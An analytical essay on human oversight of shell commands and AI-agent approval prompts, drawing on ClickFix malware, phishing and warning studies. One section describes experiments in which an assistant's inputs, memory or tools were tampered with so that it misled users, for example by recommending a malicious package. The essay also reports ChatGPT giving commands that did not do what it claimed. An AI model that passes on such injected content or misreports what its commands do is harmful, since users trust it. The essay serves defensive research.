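Since long before coding agents existed, people have been running commands that somebody else wrote. They copy a line from a web page, paste it into a terminal (the window for typing shell commands) and press Enter. As with an approval prompt, they can read the exact text first, and nothing runs until they go ahead.

### Install lines that fetch a script

Many projects offer an install line of the form `curl ADDRESS | sh`, which downloads a script and runs it without showing it to the user. *Trust as a privilege?*, a post on an open-source forum, lists Docker, nvm, oh-my-zsh and Homebrew as examples. Tournoij, in *curl to sh*, adds the e-book manager calibre, the package manager Yarn and the programming language Rust.

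The main thing a reader can check is the web address, which should belong to the project itself. If it begins with "https", the connection is encrypted, so an outsider can't easily alter the script in transit. Rust's install line adds two safeguards that the developer Jarkko Sakkinen praises. One option makes `curl` refuse unencrypted connections, and the other rules out outdated encryption. Someone replied to Sakkinen that this is secure as long as the user trusts the server to send genuine data.

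Even checking the address takes outside knowledge. Rust's install script is on a different domain from the project's main website, and a newcomer can't tell from the command alone whether that domain belongs to Rust or to an impostor who chose a plausible name.

### Unread scripts and unread programs

Critics of install lines object that people run the script without reading it and that its contents can change at any time. Tournoij wrote his essay around 2019 in reply to an article that called the practice a "glaring security vulnerability". He argues mainly that someone who runs the install line is about to run the vendor's program anyway. Hardly anyone reads all of oh-my-zsh before using it, so a dishonest vendor could hide something harmful in its code as easily as in the install script.

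Building a program from source also requires trust. Tournoij points out that it often involves tens of thousands of lines of automatically generated script that nobody checks. He agrees that package managers are safer, because they verify that a download is the one the publisher released, but many programs aren't available through them.

Critics also point out that the shell may start running a script before all of it has arrived, so a broken connection can leave the job half done. At worst, the connection breaks in the middle of a line, and a command meant to delete one subfolder deletes the whole folder instead. Developers can prevent this by wrapping the script in a function and calling it on the last line, so that nothing runs until the download is complete. Tournoij says all the projects he discusses do this.

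A server can also recognise `curl` and send it a different script from the one a browser gets, so someone who checks the script in a browser may approve something other than what runs. Tournoij replies that a trusted vendor has no need for such tricks. That is a good answer as long as the vendor controls the server, but an intruder who had taken it over might change only the script, and someone who saved and read the file would have some chance of noticing.

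The two sides mean different things by trust. Tournoij largely agrees with another writer, Chris, who distinguishes trusting a script not to be malicious from trusting it not to do anything unwelcome. A script that isn't malicious may still put files in odd places or be hard to undo. Tournoij avoids install scripts for this reason, though he considers this a matter of taste rather than security.

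This second kind of trust matters more for coding agents, since most of their damaging commands are well meant. Tournoij's main argument also assumes that the user has already chosen the vendor. When an agent proposes an install command, the agent may have picked the address, so the user has to check that it leads to the software they wanted.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people use install lines or how many read the script first. A project could count downloads from its server logs, but the logs may not distinguish people who save the script to read it from people who run it at once. The debate therefore rests on a shared assumption, plausible but apparently unmeasured, that hardly anyone reads the script.

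### ClickFix

A scam known as ClickFix exploits people's willingness to run commands they don't understand. A web page shows a fake error, such as a failed browser update, or asks visitors to prove they are human. It copies a command to their clipboard and shows instructions to press a few keys, which open a window that accepts commands, paste the text and run it. The command then downloads malware, most often a program that steals passwords.

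According to NCSC's *Week 8* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's national cyber agency, people often don't realise the page has copied anything. Tournoij had considered a similar trick, in which a page secretly changes what a visitor copies. He knew of no real attack that used it and wondered whether a weakness nobody exploits is a security problem. Microsoft first saw ClickFix between March and June 2024, and by 2025 criminals were selling kits for building the pages at $200 to $1,500 a month.

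Microsoft (2025) reports in its *Digital Defense Report* that ClickFix was the most common way attackers gained access in the attacks its Defender Experts service notified customers about. Between July 2024 and June 2025, ClickFix accounted for 47% of these attacks and phishing for 35%. Email filters probably stopped much of the phishing before it could lead to a notification, so the 47% doesn't measure ClickFix's share of all attempted attacks. In the next edition, which covers the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) still lists ClickFix-style deception among the heavily exploited methods of gaining access.

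ClickFix fraud has come in waves. The security company ESET reported that it surged by more than 500% in the first half of 2025 and made up nearly 8% of all the attacks ESET blocked. Detections rose by 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which ESET (2026) defines as December to May, but they were still lower than in the first wave. They must therefore have fallen to less than half of that level in between.

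Other reports from 2026 also describe a widespread problem. In February, the Swiss agency said that reports from the public were rising. Palmer's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (2026) describes an analysis by the security company ReliaQuest that ranked ClickFix as criminals' top method of delivering malware. UT Austin RSOC's *"Prove you're human" just became the attack* (2026) cites a Malwarebytes investigation, which found that attackers had hijacked more than 700 education and technology websites to show such pages.

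### Victims without a denominator

Most of these figures count attacks or fake pages, not people who ran a command. But Microsoft reports that in early 2025, users ran the command on thousands of devices a month, even though the devices had security software designed to detect such attacks.

The number of people who ran a malicious command can't be turned into a catch rate, because nobody knows how many others saw the instructions and declined. If 1,000 people ran a command, the catch rate would be 50% if 2,000 had seen it and 99.9% if a million had.

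The available audience figures don't show how many people pasted the command. Microsoft estimates that one network of malicious advertisements could send tens of thousands of people a day, perhaps hundreds of thousands, to scam pages, but only some of those pages used ClickFix. Wardle (2026), in *ClickFix*, cites a security lab's report that more than 15,000 people had seen one lure.

Many victims probably never looked at the text. They may not know that they are pasting a command, and the instructions tell them to press Enter right after pasting. Even a quick glance may not help, because attackers often encode the command or add a reassuring phrase, such as a made-up verification number. Microsoft thinks attackers chose the Windows Run box, a small window for starting programs, partly because most people don't know what it is for.

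ClickFix shows that seeing a command does little to protect people who judge it by its source. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*, a column about Apple computers, describes a sponsored Google result that led to ChatGPT's real web address. The page gave clear instructions, a command to copy and an explanation of what the command supposedly did. The columnist followed the instructions on an isolated virtual Mac, and the command installed malware.

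The explanation in that case came from the same people as the command, so it gave the reader no independent check. Coding agents also write both the command and its description. They rarely try to deceive anyone, but a user who approves a command because the agent sounds competent is trusting the source in much the same way.

The comparison with developers has limits, though. Wardle doubts that ClickFix would often work on people who use the terminal regularly. Developers may be more like the people who run install lines. Those people know what a shell is and decide to trust a familiar project. Developers and ClickFix victims can both run a command without checking what it does, but developers usually have better reasons to trust it.

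### Warnings at the moment of pasting

According to Tournoij, the shell zsh has for years prevented pasted text from running until the user presses Enter, and newer versions of Bash do the same. This stops a hidden line break from launching a command, but it doesn't stop ClickFix, whose instructions tell the user to press Enter.

Windows Terminal warns people who paste several lines at once. Early ClickFix pages sent visitors to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, another command window, but later ones used the Run box. Microsoft suggests that the warnings might have deterred victims and led attackers to switch. If so, the warnings worked where they appeared, but attackers moved to a window without them. The Run box is also quick to open and unfamiliar to most people, so attackers may have preferred it anyway.

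In February 2026, Wardle added a paste warning to BlockBlock, a free security tool for Macs. When someone uses the keyboard shortcut to paste into a terminal, the tool freezes the terminal, displays the text and lets them choose whether to allow it. It misses text pasted with the mouse, but most ClickFix pages Wardle knew of told people to use the keyboard.

BlockBlock's alert is itself an approval prompt that shows the literal command, and the user may not understand the command any better than before. The alert probably helps by interrupting the user and suggesting that something is wrong. Because the tool warns about every paste, Wardle limits alert fatigue by letting users approve later pastes in the same terminal session. He designed it mainly for people who rarely use a terminal and so would see few false alarms.

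Apple added a similar protection to macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two alerts. The first appears when macOS detects known malware and blocks the command. The second appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, pastes in something from a website, a chat agent, or a messaging or email app. It warns that the pasted text might be malware, but the person can still choose "Paste Anyway".

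The second alert depends on who is pasting and where the text came from, so it can appear even if Apple has never seen the command before. In *No Paste for You!*, Wardle (2026) examined the software and found that macOS records both the program that supplied the text and the one that receives it. A coding agent could similarly show the reviewer where it got a command, for instance from the user's files or from a web page it had just read. This is relevant information that the command's text doesn't contain.

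Within weeks of Apple's release, attackers were avoiding Terminal by sending people to Script Editor, another Mac program that can run code. In October 2026, Google added a warning to Chrome. According to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands* (2026), Chrome now detects ClickFix commands for people who have turned on Enhanced Protection, an optional security setting.

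There is little evidence of how well any of these warnings work. Wardle reports that BlockBlock detected a new piece of malware, which shows that the alert appeared but not whether users would have obeyed it. Apple gives no figures on what share of people choose "Paste Anyway". To judge Apple's alert, we would need that share for harmful and harmless commands separately.

### Advice not to paste, and advice to paste

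The Swiss agency advises people never to paste commands from a source they don't know. The security team at the University of Texas at Austin teaches the narrower rule that legitimate services such as Google and Microsoft never ask anyone to paste a command to prove they are human or fix an error. People can follow either rule without understanding the commands. The narrower one also allows pasting install commands, which developers are unlikely to give up.

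Neither organisation reports whether its advice has changed what people do. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists only technical countermeasures, such as limiting which programs can run and filtering network traffic. Microsoft recommends training, but also suggests that organisations disable the Run box for staff who don't need it. These technical measures can work even when someone trusts the page.

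The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* argues that AI chatbots also train people to paste commands blindly. Chatbots work with text, and a command is easier to write out than a series of clicks through menus. The columnist asked ChatGPT how to check a Mac for malware and got five procedures, all terminal commands, although ordinary apps could easily have done two of the jobs.

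None of the five commands did what ChatGPT claimed. One searched the Mac's logs for the past year, with the explanation that an empty result meant no malware had been removed in that time. But the logs on the columnist's Macs were nearly complete for only a few days, so an empty result would have meant very little. The command was harmless in itself, but it could have reassured the owner of an infected machine.

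Five procedures from one chatbot are a small sample, and the columnist didn't measure anyone's habits. In the column about the fake ChatGPT page, The Eclectic Light Company also blames search engines and the decline of professionally written articles, which suggests the trend began before chatbots. Still, attackers evidently expect people to trust AI advice. ESET describes a variant it calls AI-fix, in which attackers publish fake troubleshooting guides on AI companies' real websites, where the instructions look as if a chatbot wrote them.

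Apple has also contributed to the habit. In April 2026, a month after Apple introduced its paste warnings, *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) reported that the company had told system administrators to copy and paste a nearly unintelligible command to prepare for a change in network security. Like the instructions on the fake ChatGPT page, Apple's came with a brief explanation.

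## Experiments on phishing, warnings and deceptive assistants

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender, such as a bank or an employer, to get someone to follow a link or hand over a password. It often contains a detail that would alert a careful reader, such as a sender's address that doesn't belong to the bank. Phishing experiments measure how often people notice these details and, unlike the reports on ClickFix, include the people who weren't fooled.

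### Sorting emails and answering them

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people asked to sort phishing emails from legitimate ones caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. They could therefore tell the two apart fairly well when that was their task.

Laboratory conditions can make people look better at spotting phishing than they are. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* lists three such conditions in its own experiment: half the emails were phishing, participants knew the aim of the research, and they had no time limit.

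People do much worse in a setting closer to everyday email. In a simulation in *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 115 university students and staff dealt with messages that included four phishing emails. A request for credit card details fooled 30% of them, a fake invitation to a shared document 70%, a request for their university password 82%, and an email that seemed to come from someone they knew 88%. Being busy doesn't explain the mistakes, since participants with a heavy workload fell for 2.60 of the four emails on average and those with a light one for 2.79, a difference that could be due to chance.

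In *Phishing in an Academic Community*, Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018) sent phishing emails to 1,350 students who didn't know about the experiment. Every email contained visible mistakes. One claimed to be from PayPal but came from a Gmail address, and the amounts on its bill didn't add up. Of the 1,246 students who opened an email, 741 (59%) followed the link. The most successful email promised a $100 prize, and 83% of the students who opened it clicked.

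Clicking a phishing link is a smaller mistake than approving a harmful command, because the person can still become suspicious before typing a password, whereas an approved command runs at once.

The click rate was far lower, at 7.22%, in a test of more than 50,000 employees at the retailer Walmart, and 16.81% reported the email (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, *Phish Out of Water*, 2026). The emails contained 26 different clues of five types, and preliminary survey results suggest that the type of clue made no difference to clicking.

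We can't read the 7.22% as a miss rate, though, because at least 76% of the employees neither clicked nor reported anything, and many of them may never have looked at the email. People can safely ignore a phishing email, but an agent waits until the user answers its approval prompt, so the user has to decide.

### Reading a web address

A web address resembles a shell command in that it is a short piece of technical text whose meaning depends on the position of a few characters. Consider this made-up address:

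`https://mybank.com.accounts.example.net/login`

The link leads to `example.net`, the name just before the first single slash. Whoever owns `example.net` can put anything to the left of it, including a bank's name. Someone reading from left to right sees the bank's name first and may stop there.

Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020), in *What is this URL's Destination?*, showed 1,929 people 23 addresses and asked where each one led. Participants strongly tended to choose the organisation named in the address, wherever the name appeared. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, found that people were confident they could tell whose website an address led to, but that disguised addresses misled them.

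People reviewing commands could make the same mistake with a reassuring script name. Developers probably make it less often than the general public because they have more practice with technical text.

In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) describe how people can struggle to pay attention to a link's address, understand its structure, and decide whether it leads where they expect. These difficulties correspond closely to those of noticing a command, decoding it and comparing it with what the user asked for. They consider inattention a bigger problem than lack of education. They designed small puzzles that appear when someone clicks a link and can't be solved without looking at the address. A coding agent could similarly ask the user to pick out the folder that a command will delete, but this would be tedious if it happened dozens of times a day.

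Explanations can help people judge an address. Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021), in *I Don’t Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, tested three displays with 153 people:

| What people saw | Correct judgements of safety |
|---|---|
| The address with the domain (here `example.net`) highlighted | 65% |
| A short summary about the address | 83% |
| A full report about the address | 93% |

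Highlighting directs attention to the right characters, but the reader still needs to know whether `example.net` belongs to the bank. Pointing out suspicious details may not be enough either. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) cites a 2022 study that found that presenting suspicious details in email headers didn't improve detection.

### Permission screens on Android phones

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions, such as "Full Internet access", on the last page before installation. Users could accept all of them or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied whether people read and understood this page.

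In a survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched people install a coupon app on their own phones. Of 24 participants, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew that the page listed them, and ten had never noticed them.

Three of the ten who knew about the permissions said that they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps asked for at least one permission, so people saw the list almost every time. One participant had been concerned about apps knowing her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many asked for it. Three people are a very small sample, but their accounts are consistent with habituation.

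Few people understood the permissions. The survey asked each respondent what three randomly chosen permissions allowed an app to do. Only eight of 302 people (2.6%) got all three right, and the average respondent got 21% right. To get a question right, people had to select every correct option and no incorrect one. However, 53% of the answers included at least one correct option.

The wording caused some of these mistakes. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents knew that it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Plain English can therefore mislead people if it is vague, whereas a shell command is exact but hard to read.

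The findings on attention apply to approval prompts better than the findings on comprehension do. Android users installing an app and people using a coding agent have both already decided what they want when a security question interrupts them. But refusing should be easier with a coding agent, because the user can reject one command and keep working, while an Android user who disliked one permission had to give up the whole app. Even on Android, five of the 25 people in the laboratory study could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

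### Browser warnings that people obey

Some security messages work better. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past malware and phishing warnings about a tenth of the time in Firefox and a quarter of the time in Chrome.

The same people often ignored other warnings. Chrome's users continued past 70.2% of warnings about faulty encryption certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Firefox displayed these warnings differently, and its users continued past about a third of them. So people don't click through every warning by reflex, and a warning's type and design strongly affect whether they heed it.

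A browser shows a malware warning because a separate check has found the page dangerous, so the user only has to believe the warning. An approval prompt shows a command and leaves the user to work out whether it is dangerous, which it almost never is. The browser results are therefore encouraging for a coding agent that interrupts rarely and with good reason, but we can infer little from them about one that asks about every command.

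### Why people miss rare attacks

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated office job with 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Rarity had the same effect in the image searches that Caruso and colleagues describe.

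A perfectly sensible reader would behave in much the same way. Suppose that an email has some suspicious feature that is *L* times as common in attacks as in ordinary emails. If *b* is the share of emails that are attacks, the odds that this one is an attack are

*L* × *b* / (1 − *b*)

Suppose also that missing an attack is five times as bad as raising a false alarm. The reader should then raise the alarm if the odds are better than 1 to 5, which means that

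*L* > (1 − *b*) / (5*b*)

We can combine this rule with the earlier model of a reader who forms an impression of danger, where harmful items average 1.5 on the scale and harmless ones average 0. The results are calculations, not Sawyer and Hancock's measurements:

| Share of emails that are attacks | Evidence needed (*L*) | Attacks caught | False alarms among harmless emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 82% | 27% |
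| 5% | 3.8 | 44% | 5% |
| 1% | 19.8 | 11% | 0.3% |

The reader's knowledge and care are the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Real people may also pay less attention when they expect nothing to happen, which would lower the catch rate further.

Sawyer and Hancock point out that the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the rarer the remaining ones become, and the more likely people are to miss them.

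Whether this happens with coding agents depends on which requests the software keeps from the user. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. If an automatic reviewer blocks nine of the harmful ones, the user sees 991 requests, only one of them harmful, and will probably miss it. If a sandbox instead lets 900 of the harmless requests run without asking, the user sees 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, and has good reason to be suspicious. The first arrangement is still safer, since at most one harmful request can get through, but the user contributes very little to that safety.

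### A large trial of phishing training

Organisations often respond to such mistakes by training their staff. The largest test of this in a hospital setting covered over 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health for eight months. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that the training lowered the rate at which employees fell for phishing by just 1.7%. If this means percentage points, training prevented 17 mistakes per 1,000 test emails.

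The trial assigned employees at random, so existing differences between trained and untrained employees are unlikely to explain the result. It is strong evidence against relying on this kind of training, but it doesn't show that teaching people to read shell commands would fail. If inattention causes most phishing mistakes, as Lain and colleagues suggest, a course can do little about them. But many people also lack the knowledge to understand shell commands, and a course could provide some of that.

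Diaz and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether knowledge protects people from phishing. Students with security training clicked phishing links less often than others. But among students who answered a survey afterwards, 80% of those who said they understood phishing had clicked, compared with 28% of those who said they had never heard of it. The researchers have no convincing explanation. Students answered the survey after learning about the experiment, so some may have looked up phishing because it had just fooled them.

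### Thirty-six people judge unfamiliar software

People did much better in an experiment at the universities of Guelph and Waterloo. In *I'm regretting that I hit run*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 people without a technical background, 12 with a background in computing and 12 with expertise in security. Each participant received six programs, three of them real malware, from fictitious colleagues through an imitation of Microsoft Teams. Participants had to decide whether each program was legitimate, and could search the web and run the program on a laptop.

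The participants then judged six more programs using an added display that showed each program's processor use, the files it had opened, the countries it was connecting to and whether it had a verified publisher.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| All programs judged correctly | 162 of 216 (75%) | 173 of 216 (80%) |
| Malware recognised | 95 of 108 (88%) | 102 of 108 (94%) |
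| Harmless programs accepted | 67 of 108 (62%) | 71 of 108 (66%) |
| Median time for malware | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Median time for harmless programs | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |

People without a technical background improved the most, from 68% to 79%, while the security experts stayed at about 82%. The display was especially useful for spotting a program that pretended to install ordinary software while secretly using the laptop to generate cryptocurrency. Five of the 12 non-technical participants recognised it in the first session, and nine recognised a similar one in the second. Participants also used the list of countries, and one asked why a program would need to connect to Hong Kong.

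The overall gain is small enough to be due to chance. Practice could also explain some of it, because everyone used the display in the second session, after practising on the same three types of malware in the first. The University of Waterloo's *You're better at spotting malware than you think* says participants also got instructions about which warning signs to look for, but according to the paper, the introduction to the display suggested no strategies.

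The high catch rate came with many false alarms, as participants rejected about a third of the harmless programs even with the display. If only 1% of programs were malware, fewer than 3% of the programs they rejected would be malware. A developer who refused a third of an agent's harmless commands would make little progress.

The participants also had advantages that users of coding agents lack. They knew their job was to look for malware, half of the programs were malicious, and they spent minutes on each one. Most importantly, they could run the programs. One of the three types of malware was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files so that criminals can demand payment. All the participants recognised that something was wrong once the ransomware had changed the files, but by then it would have been too late on their own computers.

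The experiment therefore shows that people without much training can often recognise harmful behaviour when they see it. It is weaker evidence about whether they can predict it from a line of text.

### Assistants that mislead their users

Deception in phishing comes from outside, but an AI assistant can also pass on a deception without the user ever dealing with the attacker. *Are You Sure?* tested this with 303 people on the Human-Agent Trust Laboratory (HAT-Lab) platform.

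The researchers built nine scenarios, including choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report, booking transport and adding a third-party code package to a software project. In each, they tampered with the information the assistant read, its memory or its tools. Each participant completed three scenarios. The instructions encouraged participants to focus on the work and didn't mention that this was a security test.

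Participants also saw one of three warnings: a notice at the start of the experiment, a small icon and reminder next to every reply, or an alert when the assistant produced something suspicious. They had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

In the group that saw only the initial notice, participants answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8.6% of cases when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. In 2.7% of cases, they could also describe how the attack worked. The 8.6% is closer to a catch rate, because someone can refuse a suspicious action without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. But it measures only suspicion, since the study didn't require anyone to stop the assistant.

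These figures probably refer to tasks rather than people. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, which is possible if most of them noticed only one of their three attacks.

Some of the attacks were hard to see. The transport assistant added $10 to one company's fare, which a participant could hardly have noticed without checking the price elsewhere. But in another scenario, the tampering was visible in the text participants had asked for. It made an assistant write "Universität", the German word for university, in an English cover letter. This raised suspicion just 6.3% of the time among people who saw only the initial notice.

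### Technical experts and the three warnings

The technical professionals noticed slightly less than the other participants:

| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox" and argue that experts check the quality of the assistant's work but trust the way it was produced. In the scenario closest to a coding agent, the assistant recommended a malicious package with a misleading name. None of the technical professionals noticed anything wrong, while 8.1% of the others did.

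The evidence for a paradox is weak. The differences in the table are small, and the paper doesn't report a test of whether they could be due to chance. The researchers also steered people with technical backgrounds towards the software tasks, so the two groups faced different mixes of attacks. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave no visible protection. This matters for approval prompts because an expert can understand every part of an install command without knowing whether the package it names is genuine.

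The interrupting alert worked best overall, but its effect depended on the task. The share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with made-up sources. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the transport booking and from 9.3% to 15% for an assistant that managed email. The researchers attribute this to the effort involved, since people can check a letter quickly but must work harder to check fares or the origin of an email. By the same reasoning, interrupting someone to show them `make clean` does little good if they then have to search through several files to check what it does.

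The paper is inconsistent about how many people saw each warning. The text describes three groups of about 100, while the results list 183, 60 and 60. The ranking of the warnings is plausible, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Participants missed 75% of the attacks even when an alert appeared at the moment the assistant produced something suspicious. Those who missed the attack but saw reminders or alerts often trusted the assistant more afterwards. One technical professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Approval prompts could also increase trust if users take them as a sign that someone has thought about safety.

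### Delegated tasks and unsolicited emails

*Are You Sure?* argues that people who delegate a task think about whether it is done, not whether it is safe. The paper bases this on a contrast with unexpected emails, which come from outside and so give the recipient some reason to be wary. With an assistant, the attacker deceives the assistant first, and the assistant then presents the false information in its usual helpful manner, so the user doesn't see a stranger to be suspicious of.

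The argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because nobody received the same deception by email. Comparing the 8.6% with the 74.7% of phishing emails that people caught in the sorting task would be misleading, since those people were looking for phishing.

Some results suggest that trust may affect whether people notice an attack. Participants who said they had little trust in an assistant's work during a task noticed an attack 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those with more trust. But noticing something odd would also lower a person's trust, so the difference doesn't show which came first. Participants who noticed an attack had also reported slightly less trust in AI before the experiment began, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96 for the rest. Noticing the attack can't explain that earlier difference, but the difference is much smaller.

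Email doesn't always make people suspicious either. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, a message that seemed to come from an acquaintance fooled 88% of the participants, nearly three times as many as a request for credit card details. People may be less careful with any source they trust, whether a colleague or an assistant.

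## Which displays improve reviewers' decisions

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published the closest direct test of whether a better display helps people approve the right actions. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval displays, 20 to each. After two practice rounds, every participant approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set at the start, as in the example of the raw invoice rows, and the other half were harmless.

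### The same request in four displays

One of the four displays gave only a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient, which makes it the closest to a prompt with a literal command. The log display also included the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done so far. The consequence display arranged the same facts as the log around the outcome.

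For the invoices, the consequence display quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact request. A sentence just above the buttons states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send the attachment to the auditor. The display doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the outcome with the restriction. To check the sentence, they can open the recorded events it is based on.

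| | Short description | Exact arguments | Log | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Harmless requests approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
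| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

People who saw the exact arguments approved fewer harmful requests than people who saw only a description, but still approved 43%. Most of the further improvement came from showing people the restriction and the history, and a smaller part came from how the information was arranged.

After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it is unclear whether the arrangement had any effect.

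The total drop of 31 points is more reliable. Each person judged six harmful requests, and one person's answers may resemble each other. In the worst case, all six would be the same, and the comparison would rest on only 20 independent answers per display. Even then, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20 + 0.242 × 0.758 / 20) ≈ 29 points

People also refused more harmless requests as the displays grew richer, so part of the gain could come from greater caution. The earlier model, in which a reader forms an impression of each request's danger, can separate caution from better judgement. Under that model, the average distance between the impressions of harmful and harmless requests was about 1.26 with the short description and 1.77 with the consequence display. If people with the short description had only become as cautious as those with the consequence display, they would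 have caught about 57% of harmful requests instead of 45%. People with the consequence display caught 76%, so most of the gain came from better judgement.

Reviewers took twice as long to make the better decisions, at 33 seconds per command. An average coding session has about 50 shell commands, so reviewing them all would take 28 minutes, compared with 14 minutes using the short description.

The false-block rate would also be a problem in ordinary work. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, reviewers with the same error rates as those shown the consequence display would catch seven or eight of them and block about 140 harmless ones. In practice, they would probably become less strict and miss more harmful requests.

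The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. The requests concerned email, calendars, documents and purchasing, and nobody had to read a shell command. The experiment therefore shows the value of context for people who can already understand the request. With shell commands, exact arguments might help less, because many people can't decode them, and a plain statement of the consequence might help more.

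Participants still approved some harmful requests when they used the consequence display. They approved 7 of 40 requests in which the problem was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. They also approved 7 of 30 in which the problem arose through several intermediate steps, the same number as with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain those steps.

### Explaining the command

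An explanation can make a dense command understandable to someone who doesn't know its programs or symbols. *RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool that does this, a small language model trained on commands paired with expert descriptions. It explains each part of a command, summarises the whole and names the kind of attack the command might belong to.

Deng and colleagues asked 52 computer science students to compare explanations from RACONTEUR and three other models. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation helped them understand a command and decide whether it was malicious. They rated RACONTEUR's explanations best for recognising malicious commands, and mentioned explicit warnings as one of the things they liked. But the researchers didn't test whether the students caught more malicious commands with the explanations.

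In a separate test, another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, classified commands with the help of the explanations. With RACONTEUR's explanations, it caught 79.2% of the malicious commands, and 83.7% of the commands it flagged were malicious. Together with its overall accuracy of 81.8%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless commands. Current models are far more capable, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

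Deng and colleagues designed the tool for security analysts, who examine commands that an alarm system has already flagged. Users of coding agents, by contrast, mostly see harmless commands, so they have less reason to read an explanation closely.

Coding agents tend to explain commands only on request. In Claude Code, the user presses a key combination to get an explanation, but the sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation lists only the keys for cancelling and adding a comment. A developer added an "Explain this command" option to the command-line version of Codex, where the same model runs the agent and writes the explanation.

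One Cursor user asked for a similar button in a forum post, *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. The button would explain each of the command's options, describe what passes from one step of a pipeline to the next, relate the command to the agent's current task and highlight risky patterns such as recursive deletion. As a workaround, the user asked the agent in the chat.

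Such a button helps people who know they don't understand a command, but it does little for those who confidently misread one, because they see no reason to press it. For example, someone who takes `sort names.txt > names.txt` for routine tidying won't ask what it does.

Explanations can improve people's decisions about other technical text, as Althobaiti and colleagues found with reports on web addresses. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on people reading shell commands.

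An explanation based only on the command's text would also be the same for two projects whose `make clean` recipes differ. To tell them apart, the explainer has to read the projects' files or observe what the command does.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

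The first study used the ordinary record. In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so the ranking is only rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

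This is also a reason not to rely on plan approval alone, even though Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands. An agent can carry out a step badly even when the plan is sensible. The order of a summary can also hide such a step. One participant found it hard to spot where things first went wrong because the text summary listed the steps in reverse.

In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the full record. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

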